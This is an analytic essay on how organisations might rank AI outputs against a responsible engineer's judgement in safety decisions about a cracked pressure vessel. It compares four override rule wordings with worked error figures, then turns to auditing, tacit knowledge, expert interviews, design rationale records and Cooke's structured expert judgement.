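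An absolute rule that no automated output may override a qualified person might have prevented the MAX crashes, but it would also have required the Tupolev's crew to follow the controller, and it would forbid automatic reactor trips. A sensible rule therefore can't apply to all automation.

### What carries over to design decisions

None of these systems learns. The AP1000 reactor, for example, acts when chosen measurements reach preset values, according to Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document*. Engineers can write down how such a system will respond to a given set of readings and test it, but nobody can do that for a learned system that rates cracks.

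*To Certify or Qualify AI*, a set of slides by Krueger, Wortham and Szajnfarber, shows why such a system is awkward to approve. An aircraft's certificate stays valid with maintenance, but a major alteration needs new approval. Pilots take tests every year because nobody can objectively tell whether a pilot has changed, and examiners can only sample the situations a pilot might face. Installing a new version of a crack-rating system is like altering an aircraft, but the system also meets unfamiliar cases, as a pilot does. A rule that gave it the standing of TCAS would probably need to require both new approval after major changes and regular testing.

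The time available also differs. At Überlingen, the collision came 35 seconds after the conflicting instructions, leaving no time for discussion. The plant's engineer can ask for another scan, call a colleague or leave the vessel shut for a week. The need to act quickly is a major reason for letting automation act without consent, but it rarely arises in design.

ICAO ranked TCAS above the controller partly because TCAS had information he lacked. At the plant, the engineer has information the AI system lacks, so the same reasoning favours ranking her above it. Überlingen also shows that a company must rank the human and the automation the same way in every manual, whichever it puts first. The reactor trip suggests that automation can safely be allowed to stop a process if stopping leads to a safe state. TCAS had no such option, since two aircraft on a collision course can't stop.

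### Four possible wordings

In the clauses below, "the responsible engineer" means the qualified engineer for the decision, and "release" includes letting a component stay in service.

**The engineer always prevails.**

> Where an AI output conflicts with the responsible engineer's recorded conclusion, the organisation shall give effect to the engineer's conclusion.

The cracked vessel stays shut down because the engineer recorded that it was unfit. The clause binds the whole organisation, so the plant manager can't restart the vessel by calling it his own decision. A shorter draft, "no AI output shall override an engineer", would have let him do so.

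However, if the engineer calls the vessel fit when the AI system has found a second crack, her mistaken judgment prevails and the vessel restarts. The clause also does not cover the batch of a hundred unread files, unless the drafters require her to examine the evidence before reaching a conclusion.

**The AI may stop a release but never force one.**

> The organisation shall not release an item without the responsible engineer's agreement. An AI output may stop a release.

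Under this wording, the vessel stays shut down if either the engineer or the AI judges it unfit for service. The rule follows the same principle as a reactor trip, which either the operator or the automatic protection system can trigger. It suits decisions where waiting costs money but endangers nobody.

The drafters would have to define "stopping" carefully. When the work-order system blocked the engineer from taking the vessel out of service, that was also a stop, but it prolonged the danger. The clause should therefore say that an AI output can't block an action that reduces people's exposure to danger, such as a shutdown or a weight limit on a bridge. Some actions are harder to classify, such as issuing drawings for an urgent bridge repair. If an AI system stops the drawings, the weak bridge keeps carrying traffic. The clause could require the owner to close the bridge while the stop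 lasts, or let the engineer decide where no safe state exists.

The rule must also specify who can lift a mistaken stop. If nobody can, the plant will soon have several sound vessels it isn't allowed to use, and someone will look for a way to switch off the AI system.

**Either may stop, and a second engineer resolves.**

> The responsible engineer or an AI output may stop a release. A second qualified engineer, independent of the first and of production, shall then decide and record the reasons.

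Under this wording, a second engineer decides whether to release the vessel. This deals with mistaken stops and treats the original engineer and the AI system alike. But it protects the original engineer less than the previous wording, since the second engineer can release the vessel over her objection. He probably learned from the same handbooks, and she has only her memory of a few cracks to set against a calculated reliability index. If she can't explain what she saw, he may well side with the AI system.

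A second engineer who is independent of production should judge the file before he reads either verdict, then read both sets of reasons so that he doesn't miss the fact about starts and stops. A small plant may not have such an engineer and would have to hire one.

**Authority follows the type of check available.**

> If an approved fixed check tests the requirement, its result takes effect. Otherwise, the responsible engineer decides and treats any AI output as advice.

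This wording turns Tan's division of work into a rule. A program can compare the remaining wall thickness with the minimum the code allows, so its result stands even if the engineer's estimate differs. No approved check predicts how this crack will grow under the new operating pattern, so the engineer decides that question and the vessel stays shut.

The dispute is then likely to shift to whether a check exists. The manager could argue that the reliability index is a fixed check, and that the item passes because its index of 3 is above the company's limit. The calculation is fixed, but it assumes a rate of crack growth that nobody has tested for this plant. The rule would need a list of approved checks, with the conditions in which each is valid, and someone other than the manager would have to approve the list before any dispute arises. Since a specification can miss part of the requirement,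 the engineer should also be able to stop an item that has passed every check.

| Wording | AI "fit", engineer "unfit" | AI "unfit", engineer "fit" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer always prevails | Stays shut | Restarts | Protects a wrong approval |
| AI may stop, never force | Stays shut | Stays shut | Mistaken stops need a way out |
| Second engineer resolves | Second engineer decides | Second engineer decides | A sound objection can lose |
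| Authority follows the check | Stays shut, as no check covers crack growth | Restarts, unless a fixed check fails | Arguments about what counts as a check |

### What each wording does to 10,000 designs

A made-up example shows how much the wording could matter. A company reviews 10,000 designs, of which 100 are unsafe. The engineer misses 10% of the unsafe designs and wrongly stops 2% of the 9,900 safe ones. The AI system misses 5% of the unsafe designs and wrongly stops 5% of the safe ones.

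If only the engineer reviews the designs, 10 unsafe ones pass and she wrongly stops 198. If only the AI system reviews them, 5 pass and it wrongly stops 495. Suppose instead that either may stop a design and that their errors are independent. An unsafe design then passes only if both miss it:

100 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

A safe design gets through only if both clear it, so the number of false stops is

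9,900 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 683.

Compared with the engineer alone, the company stops 9.5 more unsafe designs but makes 485 more false stops, or about 51 for each additional unsafe design stopped. That is probably worthwhile for a bridge, but it may not be for a bracket whose failure would only stop a conveyor belt.

A second engineer can remove most of the false stops. If he is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors, he will receive about 687 disputed designs, 14 of them unsafe. He will pass 1.4 of the unsafe designs and release about 660 safe ones that would otherwise stay blocked.

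The company could also let him review only the AI system's stops and treat the first engineer's objections as final. He would then review about 495 designs.

| Arrangement | Unsafe designs passed | Safe designs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 10 | 198 |
| AI system alone | 5 | 495 |
| Either may stop, no appeal | 0.5 | 683 |
| Either may stop, second engineer resolves every dispute | 1.9 | 23 |
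| Either may stop, second engineer can lift only the AI system's stops | 1.5 | 208 |
| Either may stop, but the engineer accepts 80% of AI clearances unread | 4.1 | 533 |

The table has no row for the rule that the engineer always prevails, because the result depends on how she responds to the AI system's warnings. If she ignores them all, 10 unsafe designs pass. If she changes her mind about half of the unsafe designs that only the AI system caught, about 5 pass. The result under the fourth wording depends on how many dangers a fixed check can measure. If a sound check stops 60 of the 100 unsafe designs and the engineer reviews the other 40 alone, she passes 4.

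The last row shows what happens when the engineer stops reading. The AI system clears 5 unsafe designs. She accepts 4 of them unread, and has a 10% chance of missing the fifth:

5 × 0.80 + 5 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 4.1.

That is eight times as many as with careful reading, and only slightly fewer than with no engineer. A supporter of AI authority could fairly point out that it is still fewer than the 10 that a careful engineer passes alone. But that comparison depends on the AI system's 5% miss rate. If the designs are unfamiliar and the system misses 20%, 16.4 unsafe designs pass when the engineer skims, compared with 2 when she reads everything.

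The independence of the errors matters just as much. If the engineer also misses every unsafe design that the AI system misses, 5 pass instead of 0.5. If the second engineer shares all of the first one's blind spots, sending him every dispute leaves the company passing 10 unsafe designs, the same number as at the start. An NRC rule addresses this problem in nuclear plants by requiring pressurised water reactors to have equipment that starts the emergency feedwater automatically and is "diverse from the reactor trip system", from the sensor output to the final device.

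On these figures, letting the second engineer lift only the AI system's stops looks like the best starting point for decisions such as the vessel's. It passes slightly fewer unsafe designs than sending him every dispute, and no AI output can override the first engineer's objection, even with a colleague's support. It produces more false stops, all but about 10 of which are the first engineer's own. A company that finds this too many could send the second engineer every dispute, as long as he really is independent.

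### How an auditor could enforce each wording

Airlines can use recorded flight data to check whether pilots obey a ranking. Guidance from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, recommends doing this regularly for TCAS instructions. Such checks are worth making because a large share of pilots did not comply with a clear rule almost two decades after Überlingen. IFALPA reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, analysed a year of radar data over the core of Europe and found that pilots had followed only 38% of the instructions correctly and had flown in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. A second, less strict analysis found that 45% were not followed correctly.

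An auditor at the plant could, in the same way, compare the times when the AI system gave its verdict, the engineer recorded hers and the vessel's status changed. A restart while her verdict was still "unfit" would breach a rule that the engineer always prevails. But while a radar track shows what the pilot did, these records would not show that an engineer had dropped her objection after talking to the manager. The auditor should therefore be suspicious of too much agreement. In the example, two independent reviewers disagree on nearly 7% of designs. In practice their errors will overlap, which lowers that figure, but the auditor should still ask a plant that reports no disagreement in 1,000 assessments to explain why.

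The stop-only rule is the easiest to test because the software enforces much of it. The auditor can create a fictitious vessel in a copy of the work-order system and try to release it without the engineer's approval, then try again while an AI stop is in force. Both attempts should fail. She should also check the history of the AI system's settings, because staff tired of false stops could defeat the clause's purpose without violating it by raising the threshold until the system hardly ever stops anything.

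Where a second engineer resolves disputes, the auditor has to check whom he reports to and whether he wrote his own verdict first. A high release rate doesn't prove that he approves everything. In the example, a careful second engineer releases 96% of the disputed designs because nearly all of them are safe. The auditor would learn more from whether he catches planted errors.

If authority depends on the type of check, the auditor needs a list of approved checks and their approval dates. She can rerun a check, test it on deliberately flawed designs, and look for cases outside its stated conditions. Good logs make this easier. When the China Classification Society questioned the AI-designed wind turbine foundation in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, the team could trace each question to the step that had produced the result. It had also kept the solver's input files,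 with digital fingerprints that reveal any later change. These records show how the system got a number. An engineer must still judge whether the check covers the whole requirement, so the auditor has to be an engineer or work with one.

An override rule won't work if engineers are afraid to record that they disagree. The European Cockpit Association wants legal protection for pilots who report safety concerns and confidential channels to the regulator. An engineer who keeps a vessel shut against her manager's wishes needs the same protection, or she may find it safer to agree with the AI system.

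## How much of an engineer's tacit judgement can be written down?

Even if the law protects the vessel's engineer when she objects, a second engineer or an auditor needs to know why she objects. If she can put her experience of this steel into words, other people can check it. How much she can put into words depends partly on why nobody has written it down.

### Three reasons why knowledge stays unwritten

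The philosopher Michael Polanyi claimed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how. If engineering judgement is like that, a written record of it will always be incomplete. Santoro is more optimistic, since he advises building people's cues into the AI model, which is possible only if somebody can identify them.

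Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, argues that Polanyi made the subject more mysterious than it needs to be. Collins is a sociologist who began by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. He divides tacit knowledge into three kinds:

| Kind | Why it is unwritten | Example at the plant | What a record can capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Someone keeps it secret, or doesn't realise that another person needs it | The engineer knows that the plant now stops every weekend, but the assessment form doesn't ask | Nearly all of it, once somebody asks |
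| Somatic | It is a skill of the body | An inspector tilts the ultrasonic probe until the echo from the crack is sharpest | The result and a description of the movement, but not the skill |
| Collective | It depends on a community's shared sense of what is acceptable | Engineers in this industry regard some cracks as normal and others as alarming | Past verdicts and some rules, but not how to apply them to every new case |

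Collins believes people can, in principle, make the first two kinds of tacit knowledge explicit. For a bodily skill, this might mean building a machine that does the same thing. He sees no way at present to make collective knowledge explicit, though he doesn't rule out a future science that could. He gives the example of a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but it cannot judge whether the finished loaf is good enough.

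The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them, so it is easy to give up too early on writing any of it down. Collins now thinks that much of what his laser builders could not get from documents was relational. An engineer who says "I just know" may be describing a real limit, or nobody may have asked her the right question. When Roger Boisjoly objected to the Challenger launch, he could describe the black grease behind the seals, but his phrase "away from goodness" meant something only to people who shared his sense of what a good joint looked like.

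An audit record only has to let another qualified engineer check one decision, not teach the reader to do the engineer's job. The engineer checking it already shares much of the collective knowledge. A judge or a software tool does not, so the same record may be adequate for a colleague but not for them.

### The weapon designers' unwritten textbook

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded that tacit knowledge was crucial to nuclear weapon design. This work should be relatively easy to write down, because the basic physics is well established and the laboratories have had some of the world's fastest computers. MacKenzie and Spinardi even argued that if design stopped and nobody trained a new generation, the weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented.

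The study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on interviews with American weapon designers. They used programs of up to a million lines, but said that even these left out major parts of the physics. A prediction of a bomb's yield was "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured result. Designers used judgement to decide which approximations to make, which results to trust, and whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered. In the late 1980s, one laboratory handled 150 to 200 requests a month to assess such flaws for each type of weapon.

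One designer tried to write this judgement down in a classified textbook but could not, because it was "too dynamic". New designers learned by working with senior ones and took about five years to become useful.

Factory workers had the same trouble with written instructions. On one warhead, they had to strip all the oxide from a metal surface before bonding another layer to it. The makers tried several instruments, but none matched the human eye at spotting the moment when the surface turned shiny and then slightly hazy. That written description is useful, but a new worker who reads it still has to learn how much haze to look for.

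Soviet scientists had an unusually good record of the plutonium bomb, a detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs. They still had to repeat the Manhattan Project's calculations and experiments, and they took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the original project. They also had to create an industry to produce the plutonium, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only reason for the delay.

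MacKenzie and Spinardi advise treating the nuclear weapon designers' testimony with caution. Some of it was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and people whose jobs are at risk have a reason to call themselves irreplaceable. Other countries' first tests also seem to have succeeded, mostly without much personal contact with earlier programmes, which suggests that outsiders can recreate the necessary skill. The designers said that simple, bulky weapons left room for error. Judgement mattered most "near the cliff", where a compact design might fail after a small change in conditions.

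The same probably holds for pressure vessels. A written rule is enough when the wall is thick and the crack is shallow. The engineer's unwritten experience matters when the margin is small, which is also when a manager is most likely to want proof.

### Fogbank and the impurity that mattered

The weapon designers knew they had knowledge they could not write down, but the makers of Fogbank, a secret material in some American nuclear warheads, relied on something they did not know about.

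Production of Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, ended in 1989, and in 2000 the government decided to restart it to refurbish old warheads. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, most of the original staff were no longer available. The new team reconstructed the process from historical records and built a new plant. Their Fogbank was purer than the original and lacked an impurity that the warhead needed. The original records did not mention that the impurity was necessary because nobody had known it. The team eventually identified the impurity and changed the process to keep it in the product.

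After one apparent success failed its final tests, the government spent another $69 million before it had a workable process, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. TWZ reports that an official of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, told Congress the trouble had delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year.

Interviewing the makers in 1989 would probably not have revealed what the impurity did, since they didn't know either, though people often tell this story as a warning to interview experts before they retire. A sample of the old material and a chemical analysis of each batch would have been more useful, because later chemists could have compared the old product with the new. The plant should likewise keep the raw scan of the vessel, the log of starts and stops, and the cracked piece of steel if it ever cuts it out. These may help someone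 answer a question that the engineer has not thought of.

NukeWatch complains in *Curating the Stockpile* that people who wanted new weapons cited Fogbank as evidence that refurbishing old warheads would not work in the long run, when the government only had to give production more emphasis. This is a campaign group's view, but the team did recover the process, which shows that missing knowledge can be very expensive even when it isn't lost for good.

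### How to interview an engineer about a crack

An interviewer who asks an engineer how she judges cracks is likely to get a summary of the handbook. In the critical decision method, the interviewer instead asks about one difficult case she handled. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the method with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco in a study of fire commanders for the US Army, according to his *Critical Decision Method*. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor published the standard description in 1989 and reported using the method with structural and design engineers, among others. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) says the method builds on the critical incident technique, an older way of collecting accounts of notable events.

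The following interview with the vessel's engineer is invented, but follows the method's usual steps.

The interviewer asks the engineer for a real, unusual incident in which her judgement made a difference. She chooses one from four years ago, when she refused to pass a vessel of the same steel at another plant. She tells the whole story once without interruption.

To build a timeline, the interviewer retells the engineer's story in order and asks her to correct it. She now remembers that she rang the control room before she did any calculation. She had left this out the first time because it seemed too trivial.

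The decision points are the three moments when the engineer could reasonably have done something else: when she rang the operators, when she rejected the handbook's crack growth rate, and when she kept the vessel shut.

The interviewer then goes back over each decision point and asks the engineer what cues she noticed and what she knew. In "what if" probes, the interviewer changes one fact and asks whether the engineer would still have made the same decision.

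| Probe | Question | Her answer | What a colleague can now check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | What did you notice before you rang the control room? | The crack was on the side of the weld that heats up first | The scan and the heating sequence |
| Knowledge | Why did that matter? | The hot side tries to expand and the cold side holds it back, so each start strains the metal | A stress calculation for one start |
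| Past cases | Did it remind you of anything? | Two other vessels, both at plants that stopped every weekend | Their inspection files |
| Options | What else did you consider? | Running for three months and scanning again, but the crack had doubled in depth since the last scan | The two scans |
| What if | What if the plant had run without stopping? | I would have passed it for two years | Whether similar vessels in steady plants stayed sound |
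| What if | What would a new engineer have done? | Used the handbook's growth rate, and passed it | The handbook calculation |

She still can't say how many starts are too many, but she has named plants whose logs contain that information. Suppose the first vessel's crack grew from 4 to 8 millimetres between the two scans, and the log shows 320 starts in that time. That is 4/320 = 0.0125 millimetres per start. If the plant expects 240 starts before the next shutdown, the same rate would deepen the current crack by 0.0125 × 240 = 3 millimetres, possibly more, since cracks usually grow faster as they get deeper.

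One earlier vessel is weak evidence, and her estimate would need a proper test before anyone used it as a probability. But the second engineer can now dispute a figure and a mechanism rather than just a feeling.

The interviewer should also ask about a vessel that started and stopped often and stayed sound. Engineers remember the cracks that alarmed them, so the first cases they recall will tend to support their theory.

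### How far to trust the interview

The method can uncover knowledge that is missing from textbooks. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) used it with experienced nurses who cared for premature babies and often recognised an infection before the test results came back. A substantial share of the warning signs the nurses described did not appear in the medical literature of the time, and some were the opposite of the signs in adults. The nurses' apparent intuition was partly a set of cues that nobody had collected.

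Training studies also provide indirect evidence. Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon (2013) pooled studies of courses based on cognitive task analysis, the family of interview methods that includes this one. On average, trainees on these courses did 0.87 standard deviations better than trainees on other courses. The interviews evidently captured something useful, though a course can help even if some of the expert's account is wrong.

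People are often wrong about why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. An engineer recalling a case from four years ago, and knowing how it ended, may explain their choice even less reliably than these shoppers, who had only just made theirs.

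K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people are much better at reporting what they were attending to than at explaining what caused their behaviour. The interview's questions about cues should therefore get more reliable answers than its questions about reasons. The scan can confirm her statement that "the crack was on the side that heats first". It is harder to verify that this was why she rejected the vessel, but a colleague can check whether it would have been a good reason.

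Different analysts may also draw different conclusions from the same interview. Wong (2003), in *Critical Decision Method data analysis*, notes that the two key publications on the method say little about how to analyse the answers. A plant could have two analysts list the cues separately and then compare their lists. If the lists differ substantially, the record depends on the analyst as well as the engineer.

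Interviews usually last about two hours, and the analysis normally takes longer. If each interview needed eight hours of analysis, twenty cases would take 40 hours of the engineer's time and 200 hours of the interviewer's. That is too much time to spend on every vessel, but well worth it for a judgement that the plant expects to use for years, or to interview the only engineer who has seen this steel fail.

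### Recording options as well as decisions

Interviews recover judgement after the event, whereas design rationale records engineers' reasons while they are still deciding, including why they rejected the alternatives. Its best-known structure comes from Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel's *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (1970). They designed it for public planning, where people disagree about what the problem is as well as how to solve it. In it, an issue is a question, a position is a possible answer, and arguments support or oppose a position.

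The dispute over the vessel would look like this:

- Issue: May the vessel restart until the next shutdown in two years?
  - Position: Yes, for the full two years.
    - For: The AI system calculates a reliability index of 3.
    - Against: The calculation uses a growth rate from plants that run steadily.
  - Position: Yes, for three months, followed by another scan.
    - For: A second scan would show how fast the crack grows.
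    - Against: Nobody knows that it will survive three months.
  - Position: No.
    - For: A crack in the same steel doubled in depth at a plant that stopped often.
    - Against: That is one vessel, and the plant loses production.

This layout shows that the engineer is disputing an assumption behind the reliability index, so the index and her objection are not opinions of equal standing on the same question. A higher index based on the same assumption would not answer her. The layout also raises the new question of whether the handbook's growth rate applies here, which someone can investigate separately.

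Kunz and Rittel gave no formula for weighing arguments, so their structure does not determine which side wins. Three weak arguments do not add up to a strong one. For an engineering decision, the firm also has to record who decided, when, and which argument that person found decisive.

Rob Bracewell and colleagues at the University of Cambridge turned this structure into a software tool called DRed (Design Rationale editor) and worked with the jet engine maker Rolls-Royce on its use. An engineer draws the issues, answers and arguments as linked boxes and marks their status as the work proceeds. Rejected answers stay on the chart with the arguments against them, so a later engineer can see why they were rejected. Their paper *Capturing Design Rationale* (2009) reported that Rolls-Royce had added DRed to its standard design tools. Rolls-Royce engineers have also used it to diagnose faults.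 The format suits this work because each possible cause is an answer that evidence can rule out.

That is better evidence of practical value than most research tools get. But the account comes from the tool's developers and the company that adopted it, and widespread use doesn't show that later readers found the answers they needed.

### Who writes the reasons, and when

Tools for recording engineers' reasons often fail because the people who do the extra work aren't the ones who benefit. Jonathan Grudin observed in *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (1988) that software for groups tends to fail this way. An engineer who records her reasons today is doing it for someone who may read them in ten years, when she has left the firm, so she will skip it if she is behind schedule.

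The best answer to Grudin is to make the record immediately useful to the engineer who writes it. If she draws the chart to think through a problem, and then presents it at the design review instead of writing a separate report, she benefits the same week. A rule that nobody may release the vessel until the reasons are on file would also get them written, but people who write only because they have to may write very little.

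Readers also don't always benefit from a written rationale as much as expected. Laurent Karsenty (1996) gave six professional designers a past design and a document explaining its rationale. They asked most often about reasons, but the document contained answers to only 41% of all their questions. The sample was small, but it is hard for someone recording a decision to predict what a stranger will want to know. Collins would call this a mismatch between what the two people consider important, and no template can fully prevent it.

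A fixed structure can also distort what the engineer thinks. Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall argued in *Formality Considered Harmful* (1999) that people resist sorting ideas into categories before they understand them. At first, the engineer may think only that the scan looks wrong. If the software makes her choose between "issue" and "argument", she may invent a precise objection or leave the doubt out. She should be able to save the doubt as a plain note and give it a structure later, which is close to what Shipman and Marshall recommend.

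Many rationales are also tidier than the decisions they describe. In *A Rational Design Process* (1986), David Parnas and Paul Clements acknowledged that real design involves false starts and changes of mind, but advised engineers to write the documents as if the process had been orderly, including the options they rejected. That version is better for someone maintaining the design, but it can mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the engineer had a reason at 4 p.m. on the day of the restart, because it may contain reasons she found the following week. A firm can keep both the tidy version and a record made at the time, as long as it labels and dates them.

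In *AI as Consumer and Participant*, which analysed the impossible braking requirement, Siyuan Ji argues for recording reasons at the moment of decision. Ji says the reasons for a requirement usually exist when an engineer writes it, in review minutes, studies and lists of open questions, but the engineering model doesn't link to them. Human reviewers can manage without the links because they know the context and can ask a colleague, whereas an AI system fills the gap from its training. When Ji asked Anthropic's language model Claude about the 10-metre braking distance, Claude noticed the problem. But it got the physics from its training, so another AI system might answer differently, and an engineer could not tell from the engineering model which was right.

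Ji proposes that each claim in the engineering model should carry its source and status, such as whether a figure is a target or a verified result. The modelling language SysML v2 only partly supports this. Its features for recording a rationale are optional, and when an engineer links a part to a requirement it satisfies, the link has no place to explain how the part satisfies it.

The paper's example shows why a recorded source needs checking. Ji's sample record cites the braking regulation ECE R13-H as the source of its 10-metre figure for a dry road. The regulation's formula for a car at 100 km/h allows 0.1 × 100 + 0.006 × 100² = 70 metres. The sample is only meant to illustrate the format, and it labels the figure an unverified target. In a real project, though, the reference would look authoritative to anyone who did not open the regulation.

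Ji offers an argument and a worked example but no trial, and leaves the overhead of such records to future research, so Grudin's objection remains unanswered. Recording a reason immediately protects it from later revision but does not ensure that it is accurate, since the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study explained their choices immediately and were still wrong.

### When a language model asks the questions or writes the reasons

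Language models could take over much of the work of recording engineers' judgement. They can interview an engineer at any hour, transcribe her answers and arrange them into issues and arguments. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude-based interviewer had questioned 1,250 professionals about how they use AI, so large numbers of interviews are feasible. That study collected experiences and opinions but did not try to draw out anyone's technical judgement.

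*LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) describes a chatbot that interviews people about what they need from a new software system. In 33 simulated interviews, it made about as many interviewing errors as human interviewers, drew out a large share of the requirements and asked questions that fitted the context. Requirements that a person can state when asked are relational knowledge, in Collins's terms. The result therefore suggests that a chatbot could ask the engineer whether the plant's operation has changed. It is much weaker evidence that the chatbot would notice her hesitate over the scan and ask what she was looking at.

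Having a language model draft the reasons for a decision is riskier than asking the engineer for them. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou et al., 2025) compared five language models' reasoning on 100 real design problems with that of human experts. The models produced 63% to 72% of the experts' arguments, but only about 27% of the models' arguments matched any of the experts'. Of the rest, roughly two-thirds were helpful and at most about 3% were potentially misleading.

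That is a good result for an engineer who is still deciding, because the models suggested many sensible points that the experts had not mentioned. But the suggestions would be a poor record of why the experts decided as they did. If a model with the same accuracy drafted twenty reasons for the vessel engineer's objection, only five or so would be hers. Newer models may come closer, but a model that has only the file can still infer only what a competent engineer might have thought, and not this engineer's actual reasons.

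An engineer reading a draft of her reasons for a decision may not notice one she never had. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected only about a quarter of the swaps. Many gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. An engineer knows her own vessel far better than a stranger's photograph and has more at stake. But if she is tired and the draft gives four good reasons for the decision she did make, she could easily sign off on a fifth that never occurred to her.

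An invented reason can do harm even if it is technically sound. Suppose the draft of an engineer's objection adds that the crack is close to a nozzle, and she signs it. If the plant later shows that the nozzle doesn't matter, the manager can claim to have answered her objection, even though her real concern about starts and stops was never in the file.

She should therefore speak or write in her own words before the language model offers any reasons. The model can then ask neutral questions, such as what she noticed next, but should avoid leading ones, such as whether the nozzle worried her. The plant should keep the recording and link each sentence of the draft to the words it came from. Any reason the model adds should stay marked as a proposal until she accepts or rejects it. Ji wants a similar rule for everything AI contributes to an engineering model, because otherwise later AI systems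 will treat unreviewed suggestions as established facts.

A firm could also train an AI system on the engineer's past verdicts without recording her reasons. Software already recognises faces, Polanyi's own example, although nobody has written down how people do it. A system trained on 400 of her assessments might reproduce her ordinary decisions quite well. But an auditor would have no reasons to examine, and the system could hardly learn her concern about starts and stops if the assessment files do not record them.

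The plant can test how much of a signed rationale came from the engineer by giving a language model the same file, without her interview, and asking it to write the reasons for her decision. If the result is nearly identical to what she signed, her rationale contains little that depended on her, and the auditor has grounds to ask her what she saw on the scan, without the file in front of her. A match doesn't prove that she failed to think about the vessel, because good engineers often have obvious reasons.

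## How can an engineer's numerical judgement be recorded and tested?

The vessel's engineer expects the crack to grow by about 3 millimetres before the next shutdown. A colleague can't tell from that figure how sure she is, or how often she has been right when she felt this sure. Structured expert judgement is a fixed procedure for eliciting, testing and combining experts' uncertain estimates. It records her uncertainty as numbers, next to her reasons, and tests her on similar questions whose answers somebody already knows.

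### Ten questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, set out the best-known version, the classical model, in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) calls the model distinctive because it is "empirically controlled", meaning that the analyst checks the experts' judgements against facts.

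Each expert answers a question with three values, usually the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. For the growth of the crack, the engineer might give 1, 3 and 7 millimetres. This means she thinks there is a 5% chance of less than 1 millimetre, a 50% chance of more than 3, and a 5% chance of more than 7.

The engineer also answers seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but she doesn't. For example, the analyst could give her the first scan of a crack at another plant, the steel type and the number of starts, and ask how deep the crack was at the next scan.

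Her three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she judges her uncertainty well, the true values should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Suppose she and a colleague each answer ten seed questions:

| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in ten questions | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| The vessel's engineer | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
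| Her colleague | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The calibration score measures how well the counts fit the expected shares. The analyst first calculates

D = Σ s_i ln(s_i/p_i),

where s_i is the share of true values that fell in interval i and p_i is the expected share. An empty interval adds nothing. For the engineer,

D = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) ≈ 0.075.

The analyst multiplies D by twice the number of questions, which gives 1.50. Her calibration score is the chance that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least that large, which is about 0.68. Her colleague's D is 0.751, which gives 15.0 and a score of about 0.002. A well-calibrated expert would get a fit at least as bad as his only about twice in a thousand tests. His ranges were too narrow, like those of the seven engineers in the embankment study.

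The engineer's score of 0.68 is weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks. If her 90% ranges contained the true value only 70% of the time, she would still have a 38% chance of capturing at least eight of ten true values, and might score well. The chi-square figures are also rough with so few questions, because the expected number of true values in each outer interval is only 0.5. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports that the decision analyst Robert Clemen suggested the method probably needs more than ten seed questions to work well.

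### Why calibration isn't enough

An engineer could be well calibrated but give useless estimates, because a very wide range will nearly always contain the true value. Cooke therefore added an information score, which rewards narrow ranges.

The analyst chooses a background range slightly wider than all the experts' answers, here 0 to 10 millimetres, and treats every value in it as equally likely. If r_i is the share of that range in interval i, the information score for one question is

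Σ p_i ln(p_i/r_i).

The engineer's values of 1, 3 and 7 millimetres give about 0.29. Her colleague's values of 2.5, 3 and 3.5 millimetres give about 1.77, so his answer is far more informative. The analyst averages this score over all the questions and multiplies the average by the calibration score to get each expert's weight. If these answers are typical of the two, the engineer's weight is 0.68 × 0.29 ≈ 0.20 and her colleague's is 0.0018 × 1.77 ≈ 0.003, so she gets 98% of the total. An analyst who also sets a minimum calibration score of, for example, 0.05 would give him no weight.

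The combined estimate is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. An auditor who has the seed answers and every expert's quantiles can recalculate the weights and the combined estimate.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

*Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) objects to the alternative of giving every expert the same weight, because experts are rarely equally knowledgeable. It also warns against letting experts weight themselves, partly because overconfident experts would gain influence and women have tended to rate their own expertise lower than men rate theirs.

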